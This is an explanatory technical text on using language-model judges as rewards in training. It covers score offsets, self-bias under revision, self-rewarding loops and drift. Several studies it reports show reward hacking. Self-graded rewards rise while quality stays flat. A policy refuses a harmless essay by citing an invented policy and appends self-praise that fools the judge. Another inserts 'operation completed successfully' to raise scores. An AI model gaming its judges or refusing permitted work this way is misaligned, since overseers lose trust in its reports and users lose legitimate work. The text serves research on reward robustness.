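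Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). The answer scored 9 then gets an advantage of 0.75 in the fifth row and 6 in the last. This stops small chance differences from growing, but it also gives a judge with compressed scores less influence on the policy.

### When an offset does matter

An offset matters if training uses a fixed threshold. Suppose developers train the model to imitate only answers that score at least 7. If the judge scores every answer 2 points too high, the model also learns from answers that deserve a 5 or a 6.

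Rescaling scores within a group can cause a similar problem. If every answer in the group fails an essential requirement, the best one could still get full credit, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out. The paper's method spreads the scores out but keeps the group on the same side of the pass mark.

An offset also matters if it applies to only some of the answers in a group. In ordinary GRPO the policy writes the whole group, so if the judge adds the same bonus to all its own answers, the advantages don't change. But suppose a group has two answers by the judge's own model that deserve a 6 and two by another model that deserve a 7. The correct advantages are −1 for the first two and +1 for the others. If the judge adds two points to its own answers, the scores become 8, 8, 7 and 7, and every advantage changes sign.

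A model can also raise the offset if its own grade is its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. The names don't show whether these were instruction-tuned versions. When Llama's grade for its own news summaries was the reward, the grade rose to about 0.95, while the quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure was the reward, quality reached about 0.20.

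When a model's grades for its own summaries were used as the reward, they exceeded an outside measure, word overlap with a reference summary, by about 0.92. When the grades weren't used in training, the gap was 0.55. Even a good summary can score well below 1 on word overlap, so some of the 0.55 may come from the choice of measure. The extra 0.37 is better evidence that the reward inflated the grades. The researchers subtracted a running average of recent rewards, but this didn't prevent the inflation because a more generous grade still exceeded the average.

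### Self-bias in repeated revision

A model's scores for its own work can become more inflated even without training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six chat models translate sentences, write texts containing given words, and solve mathematics problems. Each model criticized its own answer, revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the revision a better score.

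For translations, a minor error cost one point and a major error five, with scores from 0 (perfect) down to −25. The researchers measured bias as the model's offset from the true score, which they mostly estimated with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. As a check, a graduate student also scored some translations from Yoruba to English:

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten revisions |
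|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 wrote about four rats that had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. Two revisions later, the translation still said the rats had diabetes and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

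Part of the increase would happen even if the judge had no bias and made only random errors. A model that keeps a revision only when its score goes up will tend to keep revisions whose scores are too high by chance. The same applies when a model picks the highest-scoring of several answers. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.75 for a single translation and 20.9 for the one it scored highest out of 32.

Larger models had less of this problem. Llama 2 70B's bias levelled off after the fifth revision, while the 7B and 13B versions became steadily more biased. Accurate feedback on errors from another program also reduced bias and improved the translations. In the example about the mice, the human score rose from −11 to −1. But that program was given the correct translation, which developers usually don't have.

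### Later rounds of self-rewarding training

In the self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model learned from its own selections. After the first round, which included the 1,630 examples of judging, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, dropped ties, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They did this twice, without adding any examples of judging:

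| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as people's | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Kendall's rank correlation with people | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| Perfect scores that went to people's top answer | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, according to GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |

The model became a somewhat better judge, mostly in the second round. With only 541 test examples, the small changes in the third round could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improved because the model had become better at following instructions in general.

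Meanwhile, its answers more than doubled in length. Even a slight preference for longer answers could cause this, because the longer answer would win more often and each round of training would make answers longer. An offset can't cause it, because the offset cancels when the model compares its own answers to the same prompt.

GPT-4 may also favour long answers, so the win rates could exaggerate the improvement. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves compared each version with a model that had only instruction tuning, and they preferred each later version by a wider margin. They may also have favoured longer answers. Yuan and colleagues describe the growth in length as an open problem and say they haven't established whether the model was exploiting its own scoring.

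Later methods choose the pairs more carefully. *CREAM* (2024) relies on pairs that successive versions of the model rank the same way. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) keeps pairs on which the model's written judgement agrees with the preference implied by its DPO training. Both approaches can filter out random errors, but not a preference for longer answers that every version shares.

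*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the losing answers from the original model and the winning ones from a more advanced version, which keeps a clear difference in quality between them. However, the two answers then come from different models, so any bias the judge has towards one model no longer cancels out.

A model can sometimes learn nearly as well from judging itself as from an outside judge. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned almost as much when it judged its own answers as when much larger models judged them.

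### A stronger judge checks the results

A fine-tuned judge can agree closely with the labels it was trained on and still be unsafe to use for training another model. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using gpt-oss-120b, an untuned judge, in place of human raters. This reference judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 chat models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores.

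Some of these judges learned by SFT to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the reference judge's reasoning and scores, then through reinforcement learning. Each judge then provided the rewards for training three instruction-tuned policies with GRPO. To limit ties, the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. The reference judge rescored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

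Every policy eventually earned close to the maximum from most of the judges it trained against. The reference judge's scores were very different:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge (alpha) | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 0.86 | Low by the end |
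| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.89 | High by the end |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the 14B judge's agreement from 0.42, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge. Larger judges without reasoning delayed this but didn't prevent it. Agreement on a fixed test set was also a poor guide to how well a judge worked in training, since the judge with the highest agreement in the table was among those that failed. Training pushes the policies towards answers that the judge overrates, and these differ from the ordinary answers in the test set.

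The success in the last row was also misleading. The researchers read about 100 answers by a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against a 4B reasoning judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing a made-up policy against writing essays. It then added a marker for the end of the response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The reference judge accepted the invented policy and gave the answer a high score. The trick still worked when the judge's prompt was changed to warn against it.

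The smaller judges may have picked up the reference judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, which would explain why the same policy fooled both. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. That placed this 8B model above Gemini 2.5. No people scored the answers, but a refusal to write a harmless essay clearly doesn't deserve a high score. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark.

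*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports similar behaviour. A policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its output, which raised the judge's scores. The developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that such phrases can't influence.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a model that was trained on a strong judge's rewards and wrote many invalid programs, but kept high scores from judges. A version rewarded by running the programs had the same problem, so the judge's rewards can't be the only cause. A quick syntax check would have exposed the problem in both models.

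### How scores drift from the truth

Zhou (2026) measured this drift directly in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B, a chat model, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first.

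After two rounds of training, the model accepted 93.8% of its answers, up from 71.6%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. It accepted 91% of its wrong answers, up from 65%. The factor a + r − 1, which measures how much of a real difference in accuracy shows up in a judge's verdicts, fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the model accepted right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones.

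The answers had changed as well as the judge's standards. The original judge, with its weights unchanged, also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, and so did judges from other families. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, so it came from the judge's rewards rather than from DPO in general.

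The effect was much smaller when the model could reason before answering. It then got most problems right, which left fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. The effect also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, scores inflated in three of five runs.

Making the judge write down its own solution before comparing it with the answer almost eliminated the error. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt just told it to recompute the solution. Like the self-written references that Krumdick and colleagues tested, this method depends on the judge's own solution being right. On programming tasks, where a 1.7B judge got most solutions wrong, the method made that judge slightly worse.

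Agnihotri and Kapoor found little drift with a much larger judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on mathematics problems, using a 26B judge built by their company. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct, calibrated beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. Accuracy on new problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the rewards came from the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards added only 0.65 percentage points.

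The judge stayed fairly well calibrated as the policy's answers changed, with a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that was built on the same language model and used ordinary token probabilities. But on problems the policy usually failed, the calibrated judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. The study doesn't establish that better calibration produces a better policy, and the paper rates that prediction as only partly supported.

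### Refreshing the judge with new labels

The policy's answers change during training, so labels on its old answers gradually become less useful, much as tuned judges become outdated when stronger models appear. Developers can collect labels on the new answers and retrain the judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process with reward models, which output a score directly instead of writing it as text. A 7B reward model provided the labels in place of humans.

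When the reward model was trained on only the first round of labels, heavy training against it eventually pushed the policy's true reward below zero. Retraining the reward model as new labels came in prevented this and narrowed the gap between its scores and the reference scores, though the benefit faded after about three rounds. Retraining on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones.

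Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also safest. A policy that had already learned to exploit an earlier reward model often failed to recover, even with a better one. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the simulated labels lacked the inconsistency of human ones, so the number of useful rounds may differ in practice.

Labelling every new answer is expensive. *RLTHF* (2025) reduces the cost by asking people to check the examples a model has probably mislabelled, then retraining the reward model and repeating the process. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, leaves training against a reward model until last so that the policy has less time to exploit it.

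New human labels can also drift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For 17 of 18 models, people became significantly more likely over time to vote that both answers were bad. The increase averaged 1.4 percentage points a month across the models, but fell to 0.19 after the researchers subtracted the trend in votes on other unchanged models.

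Developers can use the same correction when they refresh a judge. They can include some old answers in each new batch and measure how much the scores of those answers have changed. A uniform change in strictness would cancel out within a GRPO group, but it would change which answers pass a fixed threshold.
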